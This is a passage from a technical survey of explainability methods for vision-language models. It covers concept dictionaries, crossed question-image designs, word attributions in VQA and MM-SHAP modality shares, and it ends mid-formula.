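The pointing game requires the analyst to decide in advance where a word's evidence should be. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, instead look for recurring patterns in how a captioning model represents one word. For "dog", the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
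2. For each image, record the model's internal vector at the point where it first produces "dog", taken from a late layer.
3. Place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z.
4. Approximate every column as a sum of a few shared vectors, which are the concepts.

With the concepts as the columns of U, and V recording how strongly each image uses each concept, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert Z - UV \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert V \rVert_1 \qquad \text{with } V \geq 0 \text{ and } \lVert u_k \rVert \leq 1$$

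The first term penalises approximation error. The second adds up the entries of V, which favours solutions where only a few concepts contribute to each image. Because V must be non-negative, a concept can contribute strongly, weakly or not at all, but never negatively. For example, a photograph of a small black dog might be represented as 0.7 of a "black" concept plus 0.5 of a "puppy" concept.

Parekh and colleagues interpret a concept by looking at the five images that activate it most and at the words the model would produce by decoding its vector. They learned 20 concepts for each of several words in COCO captions. The concepts for "dog" included black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running or playing, herds, dogs with cats, and hot dogs. A mean heatmap for "dog" would have combined images of dogs and hot dogs without showing that the word had two meanings.

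The concepts were fairly distinct. Pairs of concepts for "dog" shared an average of 8.6% of their words, compared with 50.1% when the researchers grouped the vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method. To test whether the concepts fit new images, the researchers used CLIP to score how well each test image matched the words of its strongest concept. For "dog", the score was 0.610, compared with 0.519 for random words and 0.783 for human captions. For "bus", a simple method that assigned each image to the nearest of a few stored examples scored 0.667, slightly better than the dictionary's 0.634. Because the captioning model uses a CLIP image encoder, CLIP may share some of its errors and score the concepts too highly.

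Unlike TCAV, the dictionary needs no example pictures of each concept, so it could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. For example, a dictionary for "woman" might contain a concept for umbrellas, and V would show how many images use it.

However, this would not show that umbrellas make the model write "woman". The vector may encode the umbrella's presence without that information affecting the choice of word. Parekh and colleagues say they aim to understand the model's representations, and that explaining its output would require also measuring each concept's importance. The pointing game for "woman" reveals less about what the model represents, but its maps do measure an effect on that word's probability.

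The first step of the procedure also limits its use in an audit, because it keeps only the images where the model and a person used the same word. This excludes images where the model called a woman a man or mentioned a dog that wasn't there. Parekh and colleagues chose this rule to make the concepts easier to interpret visually. An analyst looking for bias could build a second dictionary from the mistaken captions and check which concepts appear only there.

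## Aggregating over questions

Unlike a caption, which can describe anything in the picture, a question asks about one thing. If a model answers from the relevant part of a photograph, its heatmap should change when the question changes. Checking this requires varying the questions and images separately, which is hard with most datasets because people wrote each question for a particular image.

### Grouped and crossed designs

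Studies usually take many questions about many images, sort the questions by type (colour, counting, yes/no and so on) and average the attributions within each type. This suits semi-global claims such as "in colour questions, most of the attribution falls on the named object", but it cannot show whether a difference between types comes from the questions or from the images paired with them.

Suppose people ask about the weather in beach photographs and about colours in street photographs. The analyst measures the share of the attribution that falls on the sky, for two invented models:

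| Photograph | Question | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street | Colour | 10% | 10% |
| Street | Weather | 60% | 10% |
| Beach | Colour | 10% | 60% |
| Beach | Weather | 60% | 60% |

The grouped design contains only the first and last rows, where the two models have identical shares. A crossed design pairs each question with each photograph, which adds the middle rows. When the photograph is fixed, changing the question shifts Model A's share by 50 points but leaves Model B's the same, so Model A's maps depend on the question, while Model B's depend on the image.

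Crossing 50 images with the same ten questions gives 500 maps, but the sample is still 50 images and only ten questions. The standard error has to account for the repetition of both images and questions, and ten wordings are few for a claim about colour questions in general.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, ran a crossed test on three small text generators: two Gemma 4 models and a version of one that they had trained to judge the outputs of computer-vision methods. They took the attention from the answer position to the image, marked the quarter of the image that received most of it, and compared these quarters between inputs. The overlap is the area two quarters share, divided by the area they cover together. The ranges are across the three models:

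| What changed | Questions about photographs | Judging outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the wording | 76–78% | 78–89% |
| The question or criterion | 27–29% | 67–81% |
| The image | 17–22% | 31–61% |

Two quarters placed at random would overlap by about 14%. For ordinary questions about 200 photographs, a new question therefore changed the map almost as much as a new image did. The first row shows how much a map changes when the meaning stays the same.

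In the judging task, each image showed several outputs side by side, and the model had to pick the best one on a criterion such as sharpness. Changing the criterion barely changed the map. Vu and colleagues suggest that this is because each criterion applies to the whole output, so the model has to look at every option whatever the criterion. However, the models were no more accurate when given the correct criterion than when asked which output was better overall, so they probably made little use of it. Results from the same three models therefore support opposite claims about how much the question affects the map, depending on the kind of question.

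Attention sinks also affected the comparison. About a tenth of the image tokens received 86% to 91% of the attention under every prompt. When Vu and colleagues excluded these tokens, the overlap between different judging images fell from 61% to 30% for the smallest model. Its sinks apparently stayed in similar places across images, although these images also shared a tiled layout that ordinary photographs lack.

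A cheaper crossed design needs only one extra prompt per image. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) records the attention map for the question, subtracts the map for a request to describe the image, and keeps the positive part:

$$A^{\text{rel}} = \max\big(A^{\text{task}} - A^{\text{ref}},\, 0\big)$$

Subtracting the attribution for the description from the attribution for the question removes whatever the two prompts share, including evidence that the answer depends on. If a patch of sky has an attribution of 0.10 for a weather question and 0.02 for the description, 0.08 remains. But a bus that fills the photograph might have 0.30 for a colour question and 0.28 for the description, which leaves 0.02.

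Each question in a crossed design should also start a new conversation. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), which covers 14 models, reports that asking earlier questions about a scene increases the share of attention that goes to the target of a later question. If an analyst put ten questions in one prompt, the attribution map for the tenth would partly depend on the other nine questions.

### Early studies of questions

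The early aggregate results come from answer classifiers that were much weaker than current models. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2016) scored each word in a question both by gradients and by how far the answer's probability changed when the word was dropped. It then computed, for each part of speech, the probability that a word of that kind was the most important in its question. Question words such as "what" and "how" came first, followed by adjectives and nouns. Because this is a probability per word, a part of speech does not rank higher just for being common. But the measure does favour words in short questions, where fewer other words could be the most important.

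Goyal and colleagues compared image heatmaps with maps of human attention on 1,374 pairs of questions and images. To make the human maps, people were shown a blurred image and sharpened the regions that helped them answer the question. The mean rank correlation with these maps was 0.173 for occlusion and 0.292 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. The correlation between different people's maps was 0.623.

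Goyal and colleagues concluded that the model may implicitly attend to relevant regions. They compared its heatmaps against a random map, which scores zero, but a map with a bright centre might score above zero on any photograph. A control would compare each heatmap with the human map for a different question about the same image. If the correlation stayed as high, the agreement would come from the photograph, not the question.

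Later results conflict on how well attributions match human attention. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) used the same human dataset and found correlations of about −0.20 for the text generators LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. Shen's GLIMPSE had a correlation of 0.250 with human maps. The attribution method may well account for much of this difference, so we can't judge from either figure alone how human-like a model's use of the image is.

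Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, cut questions short instead of attributing answers to words. They gave three classifiers the first half of each question:

| Model | Accuracy with the full question | Share of it kept with half the question | Answers already final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN+LSTM | 54% | 68% | 40% |
| ATT | 57% | 74% | 49% |
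| MCB | 60% | 67% | 45% |

The baseline for the 68% figure is accuracy with no question. CNN+LSTM, the simplest of the three models, was right 24% of the time from the image alone, which is 44% of its full accuracy. Half the question raised that share from 44% to 68%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost without the question.

The results differed by question type. On yes/no questions, ATT reached its full accuracy after the first few words, while CNN+LSTM needed at least 35% of the question. When Agrawal and colleagues dropped one part of speech at a time, removing question words changed the most answers overall, but not within two of the three question types. Adjectives mattered most for yes/no questions, probably because many of these are about attributes ("Is the cup empty?"), and nouns mattered most for questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number.

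They also tested the models by holding the question fixed and varying the image. The dataset contained 263 questions that people had asked about at least 25 images each. For 56% of these questions, CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half of the images, compared with 42% for ATT and 40% for MCB.

A model may repeat an answer without ignoring the image, because the images were not a random sample. People wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, and they asked "What covers the ground?" when snow covered it. On questions where CNN+LSTM repeated its answer for just over half of the images, its accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall accuracy. Pairing questions with images at random would remove this bias, but it would also pair questions about zebras with photographs that have none. As a compromise, the VQA 2.0 dataset contains pairs of similar images that have different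 answers to the same question, so the question makes sense for both.

### Counting the top words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, turned word attributions into a claim about a whole dataset and then tested it. Their model was an answer classifier with 3,000 possible answers and an accuracy of 61.1% on the validation questions of VQA 1.0, which people had written about COCO photographs. The procedure had four steps:

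1. Attribute the probability of the model's answer to the question words with integrated gradients. The baseline keeps the image and replaces the question with padding, because the aim is to study the question alone.
2. Leave out every input for which the model gives the same answer to the empty question.
3. Count how often each word has the highest attribution in its question.
4. Keep only the k words with the highest counts, delete all other words from every question, and measure the accuracy. Repeat for different values of k, from 0 to 5,305.

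The six words with the highest counts were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to determine the answer type and then picks one of the few answers of that type it can give for the image.

Their best-known result is that the single word "color" preserves more than 50% of the original accuracy. The empty question makes this less striking:

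| Words kept | Share of original accuracy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| "color" | More than 50% | More than 30.6% |
| All | 100% | 61.1% |

The word itself therefore adds about 3.5 points or somewhat more. The whole gain must come from questions that contain "color", since every other question is empty in both of the first two rows. If a tenth of the questions contained the word, an overall gain of 3.5 points would mean a gain of about 35 points within that tenth. This would be strong evidence that "color" is important in colour questions, but it provides no information about the other nine tenths.

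Mudrakarta and colleagues take the 44.3% as a sign that the model relies largely on the image. But a classifier that always gave the most common answer would also be right fairly often, without using the image.

The counts in step 3 favour frequent words, as counts of anchors do in text classification. This is reasonable for step 4, because keeping a common word restores part of many questions. However, keeping the most frequent words, chosen without attributions, might restore the accuracy just as quickly. Without a comparison to this baseline, the rising accuracy does not show that the attributions identified the right words.

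In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) computed both the total attribution of each word and its average per occurrence. He reports that "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently received high attributions, which suggests that frequency is not the only reason they rank highly. He considered only words without content of their own, so his results do not show whether nouns or adjectives would have had higher averages.

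### Inputs left out of the count

Mudrakarta and colleagues exclude inputs in step 2 because integrated gradients are not informative when the input and the baseline have the same prediction. This is sensible for a single explanation, but in an aggregate it removes the inputs where the question mattered least to the answer. If 30% of the inputs have a total word attribution of 0.1 and the others have 0.6, the average is 0.45 over all inputs but 0.6 after the exclusion. Reporting only the second figure would make the model seem more dependent on the question than it is.

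The exclusion can also change which words rank highest. Suppose the model answers "yes" to an empty question. Step 2 then removes every question to which the model answers "yes" and keeps those to which it answers "no", so there are many fewer questions in which "is" can rank first. The words in some of the removed questions may also have affected the model's output. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.4 with the empty question to 0.9 with the full one, integrated gradients divides the increase of 0.5 among the words, even though the answer is the same.

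This problem does not affect the accuracy figures, because Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words from all the validation questions. Only the order of the words depends on the exclusion. When a study averages the attributions directly, leaving out inputs can affect the result, so the study should at least report what share it left out.

### Changing the questions

The word counts suggested that the model relied little on nouns. To check this, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with one of ten nouns that consistently had low attributions, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so the subject often made no difference. An empty question could have preserved at most about 44% of those answers, so the remaining words clearly affected some of them.

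They also added phrases to the start of each question that barely changed its meaning. Three phrases contained words with high counts and three did not:

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three combined | 19.0% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
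| All three controls combined | 46.9% |

In the combined rows, a question counts as correct only if no phrase in the group makes the answer wrong. Combining three attempts lowers accuracy by itself, so 19.0% should be compared with 46.9% rather than with the original 61.1%. Phrase length does not explain the difference, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words but differ by 17 points. This is better evidence than the result for "color", because the attributions predicted which phrases would lower accuracy, and the control phrases lowered it much less.

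Halbe's follow-up found a weaker effect. He tested two classifiers on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. One of them, Q+I+A, had the same architecture as the model of Mudrakarta and colleagues:

| | Pythia | Q+I+A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| With "answer this for me" | 46.3% | 45.9% |
| With "in not many words" | 42.3% | 44.5% |
| Empty question | 35.4% | 38.4% |

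The gap between the two phrases shrank from 17 points to 4 for Pythia and 1.4 for Q+I+A. Several things could explain this. Halbe took his attributions from a different model on a different dataset, and "answer this for me" was not a clean control because it contains "this", one of his high-attribution words. Many VizWiz questions have no answer, which limits how far accuracy can fall. When his strongest phrase made Pythia reply "unanswerable" to 97% of the questions, Pythia was still right 38.2% of the time. A list of important words from one model may therefore not apply to another.

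### Instructions and question formats

The results of deleting words are harder to interpret with a current text generator. The prompt usually contains instructions and a chat template as well as the question. If only "color" remains of the question, the model may list every colour in the picture or ask what the user means. The answer would count as wrong for reasons that have little to do with which words the model normally relies on.

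The format of the question can also change the heatmap. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 10,000 questions about GQA photographs in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice forms. This is a crossed design, since every photograph appears with all three forms. In the generator Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 19% of the attention fell on the target object for open-ended questions, 12% for yes/no and 13% for multiple-choice. They measured this with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers to trace both direct and indirect routes.

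In a grouped comparison, such a gap could come from the photographs or topics that tend to accompany yes/no questions. Here the photographs are the same, although the content of the questions may differ slightly. For example, Fan and colleagues give "How many dogs are there?" and "Is there a dog?" as two forms, but the second requires finding only one dog. Changing the question's form caused about three times as much variation in the attention as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

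They then raised the model's attention on the target object in the yes/no and multiple-choice versions to the level it had in the open-ended version. Accuracy on the GQA questions rose by about 1.3 points. The shift in attention therefore seems to cause some errors, but the gain is small. Analysts comparing question types should still keep the format constant or report each format separately.

### Free-form answers

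Xing and colleagues compared question types in three generators: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. Because the answers were whole sentences, they first had to choose which tokens to explain. For each token aₜ they compared its probability given the image I and given a fully blurred version Ĩ, with the question and the earlier tokens unchanged:

$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid I, a_{<t}) - \log P(a_t \mid \tilde{I}, a_{<t})$$

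A token whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.03 has a log ratio of 3.0, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 has a log ratio of 0.05. In one answer, once the model had begun the name "Leonardo da Vinci", the remaining tokens of the name hardly depended on the image. Xing and colleagues kept the tokens whose log ratio was above a threshold and searched for a heatmap that explained their combined log-probability.

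They always left out the first token, which often determines the structure of the sentence. This may do little harm with their open-ended questions, but in a comparison that included yes/no questions, the first token would often be the answer itself, and the map would explain only the words after it.

To study where a model gets its visual evidence, they also excluded whole questions, keeping only those for which the image clearly changed the answer's probability in all three models. This left 35% of one benchmark, 47% of another and 34% of a third. Mudrakarta and colleagues similarly kept only the inputs where the question had changed the answer. The results therefore describe only questions that need the image. Adding a fourth model could remove more questions and so change the results for the first three.

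They chose 100 of the remaining questions at random, sorted them into five types and judged by eye whether each heatmap covered a plausible region. The models tended to answer questions about the whole scene correctly, with plausible maps. On spatial and reasoning questions, the models often gave wrong answers even when the map covered the right region. Cambrian did well on counting questions, but its maps often highlighted regions that people would not have chosen. With about 20 questions per type, a share of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±22 percentage points, so only large differences between types are informative.

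The length of the answer matters as well as its wording. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the answer tokens to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This lowered accuracy on counting questions when the model reasoned step by step before answering, but when it answered directly, accuracy did not fall as long as the question tokens could use the image.

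For direct answers, much of the visual information seems to reach the answer through the question tokens. Similarly, Vu and colleagues found that blocking attention from the question to the image lowered the probability of the answer by 25% to 35%. A map of the attention from the answer tokens alone can miss this route, so using such maps to compare direct and step-by-step answers could make the direct ones appear to depend on the image less than they do.

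Other text in the prompt can change the result even when the question stays the same. Osaka and colleagues asked how many objects of a given colour a picture contained, and in some prompts they listed every object with its colour. With this list, blocking the answer's attention to the image during step-by-step reasoning no longer reduced accuracy. Accuracy still fell when the list left out the colours. Colour questions that come with captions or text read from the picture can therefore depend on the image much less than colour questions without them. An analyst can group questions by whether the prompt already contains the answer, as well as by type.

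## Measuring how much the text and the image each contribute

An analyst needs a number for each modality, or kind of input (here text and image), to say how much less a colour answer depends on the image when the prompt already lists the colours. Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to provide these numbers. It computes Shapley values for all the parts of an input, then the text's share of their total absolute value. Averaging this share over a dataset gives a figure for the model as a whole.

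### How MM-SHAP works

The procedure for one image and its text is as follows:

1. Divide the text into tokens and the image into a grid of patches. Longer texts get more and smaller patches, so that both modalities have similar numbers of parts. Most inputs had 16 patches.
2. Pick a random subset of the parts to keep, drawing from both modalities at once. Replace every other text token with a special mask token, and turn every other patch black.
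3. Run the model and record its output, such as the probability that the image and caption match. Repeat this for 2p + 1 subsets, where p is the number of parts.
4. Use these outputs to estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each part.
5. Add up the absolute values within each modality and compute the text share, which Parcalabescu and Frank call T-SHAP:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

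The image share is what remains after subtracting the text share from the total. For an input split into 40 parts, the estimate requires 81 runs of the model instead of about a trillion. It took 2 to 15 seconds per input, depending on the model.

Suppose the three words of the caption "a red bus" have Shapley values of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20, and the four image patches have values of 0.30, −0.08, 0.05 and −0.05. The absolute values total 0.32 for the text and 0.48 for the image, so the text share is 40%. With signed values, the image total would be 0.22 and the text share 59%. The signed values of all words and patches add up to 0.54, which is how much the match probability rises from a fully masked input to the full one. The absolute values also count effects that cancel out, so a text share of 40% does not mean that the text produced 40% of this rise.

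Patch size matters for the same reason. If the patches with 0.30 and −0.08 formed one larger patch with a value of about 0.22, the image total would fall to 0.32 and the text share would rise to 50%. Two studies that use different patch grids could therefore report different shares for the same model.

Parcalabescu and Frank black out the pixels before the model processes the image. LXMERT works with features of detected objects, and one object's features can contain information about its surroundings, so masking the features instead would leave traces of the hidden regions. In the text, they replace words with a mask token. LXMERT and ALBEF, another model in the study, learned to predict masked words during training, but CLIP did not, so the token may remove a different amount of information in each model, which would affect comparisons of their text shares.

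### Results for CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF

ALBEF first encodes the image and text separately, then combines them in further layers. Parcalabescu and Frank tested four versions of it, each tuned for a different task. They used matching and random captions for COCO photographs, as well as VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each image with a correct caption and with one that a changed phrase makes wrong. The text shares were:

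| Model | Correct VALSE captions | Matching COCO captions | Random COCO captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF, image search (COCO) | 60.9% | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| ALBEF, image search (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.0% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| ALBEF, answering questions | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.8% |

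The standard deviation of the share across inputs was about 12 points. These models date from 2019 to 2021, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether vision-language models in general relied more on text or on images. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that it depends on the model, and the first column supports this.

The other two columns show how an average can hide a difference between groups. An equal mixture of matching and random captions would give LXMERT a text share of 49% and CLIP one of 52%, so both models would look balanced. But LXMERT's share differs by 27 points between the two groups, while CLIP's differs by less than 3. A larger standard deviation in the mixture would be a sign of this difference. For example, if LXMERT's standard deviation were 12 points within each group, it would be about 18 in the mixture.

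LXMERT's average text share barely changed when only one phrase in the caption was wrong, at 43.7% for the wrong VALSE captions and 41.9% for the correct ones. Anyone reporting LXMERT's text share therefore has to state what proportion of the captions match their images and how badly the others mismatch.

The text share can also barely change when the model's performance changes a lot. In one of VALSE's counting tests, the wrong captions contain small numbers and the correct ones larger numbers, to catch models that prefer small numbers. LXMERT preferred the correct caption 42.6% of the time in this test, compared with 69.2% in the test where the correct numbers were small. Its text share was 46.4% and 47.3% respectively. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, but an analyst who looked only at text shares would not notice a preference for small numbers.

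### Averaging the shares

Parcalabescu and Frank justify averaging the shares by the additivity of Shapley values. Additivity means that if an output is the sum of two others, a part's Shapley value for that output is the sum of its values for the other two. This would justify averaging a part's signed values over several outputs. It does not extend to absolute values, because scores of opposite sign cancel when added but their absolute values do not. Dividing by a total that differs from input to input also breaks additivity.

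The mean share is still a legitimate statistic, but the reason for using it has to be that each input should count equally, which is not the case in the pooled share. For an input i, let sᵢ be the share of one modality and wᵢ the total of both. The pooled share, on the left, is related to the mean share by

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar{s} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\bar{w}}$$

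The mean share and the pooled share agree only if the share is uncorrelated with the total attribution. In the earlier example of two questions, the image had a mean share of 50% and a pooled share of 83%. The difference of 33 points is the covariance between share and total (1.8) divided by the mean total (5.5). Reporting both figures would show whether the balance between text and image depends on the size of the attributions.

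The mean share counts every input equally, even those where neither modality affects the output much. The ALBEF version tuned for answering questions labelled every VALSE caption as wrong, but still had a text share of 62.4%. A model could have this share whether its output changes greatly with the input or hardly changes. Reporting the average of Φ_T + Φ_I beside the share would distinguish the two cases.

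### What can push a share towards 50%

With only 2p + 1 subsets, the Shapley values are rough estimates. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that using more subsets makes very little difference to dataset averages, because the errors average out. The errors do average out for signed values, but not for absolute ones, as explained above.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model uses one patch, with a value of 0.45, and one word, with a value of 0.15. The input has 15 other patches and 15 other words, which have no effect. The true text share is 25%. If the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, each irrelevant part gets an average absolute value of about 0.016, which adds 0.24 to each modality:

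$$\frac{0.15 + 0.24}{0.15 + 0.24 + 0.45 + 0.24} = \frac{0.39}{1.08} \approx 36\%$$

Averaging over a million such inputs would still give about 36%. Using ten times as many subsets per input would cut the errors to about a third and lower the text share to 30%. With equal numbers of words and patches, the errors pull the share towards 50%. If there were 30 irrelevant words instead of 15, the text share would be 48%, because more of the total error would come from the words.

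This is a particular concern for results close to 50%, such as CLIP's. Parcalabescu and Frank consider CLIP's balance unsurprising because the model keeps image and text separate until the final comparison. They may be right, but large sampling errors could produce the same figure. Recomputing the shares for some inputs with ten times as many subsets, as they did for their individual examples, would help test this. If the average moved away from 50%, sampling errors would be part of the explanation.

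Even exact Shapley values can give 50% for two very different models. Treat the whole text and the whole image as two parts, and suppose that the models have these outputs:

| Visible parts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Image only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The text and image each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models, although Model A adds up two separate pieces of evidence and Model B responds only to the combination. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes a modality's contribution, which MM-SHAP measures, from the interaction between modalities. For interaction, the survey describes EMAP, which tests whether the output is a function of the text plus a function of the image. In the table, subtracting both single-modality outputs from the output for both modalities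 and adding back the output for neither gives 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

### Measures based on accuracy

Other measures ask how much accuracy a model loses without one modality. For LXMERT on the VQA dataset, where its full accuracy is 72.5%, Parcalabescu and Frank report these figures:

| Measure | Image | Text | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SHAP | 48.5% | 51.5% | Share of the absolute attribution for the output |
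| Perceptual Score | 32.5 | 41.6 | Accuracy lost when a random image or question replaces the right one |
| Accuracy after deletion | 31% | 8% | How often the model is right without the image or the question |

In the last row, LXMERT loses 41.5 points without the image and 64.5 points without the question. These losses add up to 106 points, more than the full accuracy, because many answers need both. They are therefore not shares of a whole and can't be meaningfully converted into percentages for comparison with MM-SHAP's. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the results of deletion depend more on the task than on the model. A question that begins "How many" at least narrows the answer to a number, while a picture alone doesn't show what the user wants to know.

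*Perceptual Score* (2021) measures a modality's contribution as the normalised difference between the model's accuracy with all modalities and its accuracy without that modality's influence. To remove this influence, the analyst swaps the images or the questions between inputs. The score is negative if the modality lowers the model's accuracy. Swapping images also avoids blacked-out patches, so the model receives only real images.

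However, random pairs of questions and images may be unrealistic. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that the exchange changes the distribution of the dataset and removes any connection between the exchanged modality and the other modality or the right answer. The score therefore partly measures how closely the modalities were related in the original data. *SHAPE* also argues that replacements from the same class and from other classes can have opposite effects. If half of the replacements raise accuracy from 70% to 80% and the other half lower it to 60%, the overall accuracy is still 70% and the score is zero, even though the exchanges changed many answers.

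Neither accuracy measure suits tasks in which the model judges whether an image and a caption match. If a model correctly rejects a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat, it will probably also reject the caption when the picture is replaced with a random one or removed. Its accuracy then stays the same, so the image seems not to matter, even though the model may have compared it with the caption.

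The Perceptual Score suggests that LXMERT relies more on text, while another study from 2021, by Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, found that the image mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank side with the second study because LXMERT's text share is 41.9% on VALSE. But the Perceptual Score in the table is for VQA, where MM-SHAP also gives text a slightly larger share, at 51.5%. The text share is 57.8% on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. At least part of the disagreement may therefore come from the tasks rather than the measures.

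Comparing a vision-language model with a separate text-only model is less reliable than any of these methods. Sim and colleagues note that the extra parameters for processing images can improve a model's results even when the visual information is irrelevant.

### Text generators

MM-SHAP needs an additional step for text generators, because each input part has a separate Shapley value for every token of the output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, first divide the values for output token t by their absolute total, and then average over the T output tokens:

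$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

They then compute the text share from these averages as before. The division stops tokens with large Shapley values from dominating the result.

Because the averages keep the sign, effects on different output tokens can cancel. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and a patch has a ratio of +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second, while a word in the question has +0.7 for both. The patch accounts for 30% of the attribution for each token, but its average is zero, so the text share for the whole answer is 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a text share of 70%. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge the best way to combine the tokens is an open question.

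They tested four generators with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024, on 100 inputs from each dataset. For VQA, the text shares and accuracies were:

| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer | Text share, reasoning before the answer | Accuracy without / with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 72% / 31% |
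| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | 39% / 26% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 61% / 39% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 86% / 84% |

The text outweighed the image in every task tested. Its average share was 84% to 97% for answers and 60% to 89% for explanations, including reasoning. Sampling errors are unlikely to have caused these high values, because the text and image again had similar numbers of parts, so errors would have pulled the shares towards 50%.

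Parcalabescu and Frank report that the image contributed 1 to 30 points more to explanations than to answers, a statistically significant difference. The difference was generally larger when the model reasoned before answering, although LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was an exception on VQA. A higher image share was not associated with better answers. BakLLaVA's accuracy fell by 41 points when it reasoned first, even though the image contributed much more to its reasoning than to its direct answers.

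Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these generators are much more text-centred than CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF. They may well be right about the direction of the difference, but its size is uncertain because the measurements also differ. The generators produce tokens instead of match scores, their images usually had 36 patches instead of 16, and their prompts contain instructions. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompt labels two captions A and B, and the model has to produce the letter of the correct one. Masking "A" or the instruction could greatly reduce the probability of the letter whatever the image shows. The text's share would then be high partly because the text sets the format of the answer.

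A model can also have similar text shares for its answer and its explanation while using different parts of the input for each. Parcalabescu and Frank test for this by computing the cosine similarity between the averages φⱼ for the answer and those for the explanation. A value of 1 means that every part contributed in the same proportion to both. On VQA, mPLUG-Owl3 had text shares of 85% for the answer and 83% for the explanation after it, but a similarity of only 0.43, which was the highest of the four models. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the similarity was −0.07.

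### Small image shares

A low image share does not mean that the image has little influence on the answer. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Qwen2.5-VL rated how concrete a word is on a scale from 1 to 5 while also receiving an image. The prompt asked about the word and not the image. For the word "nature", which people rated 2.92 on average, the researchers computed integrated gradients and added up the absolute values for the image tokens and the text tokens:

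| Image | Image share | Model's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 3 |
| Photograph from ImageNet | 7.8% | 5 |
| Photograph from Wikimedia | 9.9% | 5 |

The text share was above 90% in every case, but replacing the white image with a photograph changed the rating from 3 to 5. The text probably received most of the attribution because it contains the instruction to produce a number from 1 to 5, while the image affected which number the model produced. The white image had the lowest image share even though it differs from the black baseline in every pixel, so brightness alone does not explain the increase in image share.

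These shares come from a single word, so they remain a local explanation. Qwen2.5-VL also rated how easily each of 1,023 hard-to-picture words evokes a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 7. Its root-mean-square error was 1.65 with a white image and 2.34 with photographs from ImageNet. The photographs clearly affected its ratings, but these errors do not measure the average image share.

### Image influence word by word

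Chen and colleagues leave the text unchanged and measure how much the image affects each generated word. Their method, EAGLE, has already ranked the image regions by importance. It starts with only the first region visible, adds the others in order, and records the probability pₜ(r) of word t when r regions are visible. With n regions in total, the word's influence score is

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{n}\Big[p_t(r) - \min_{j} p_t(j)\Big]$$

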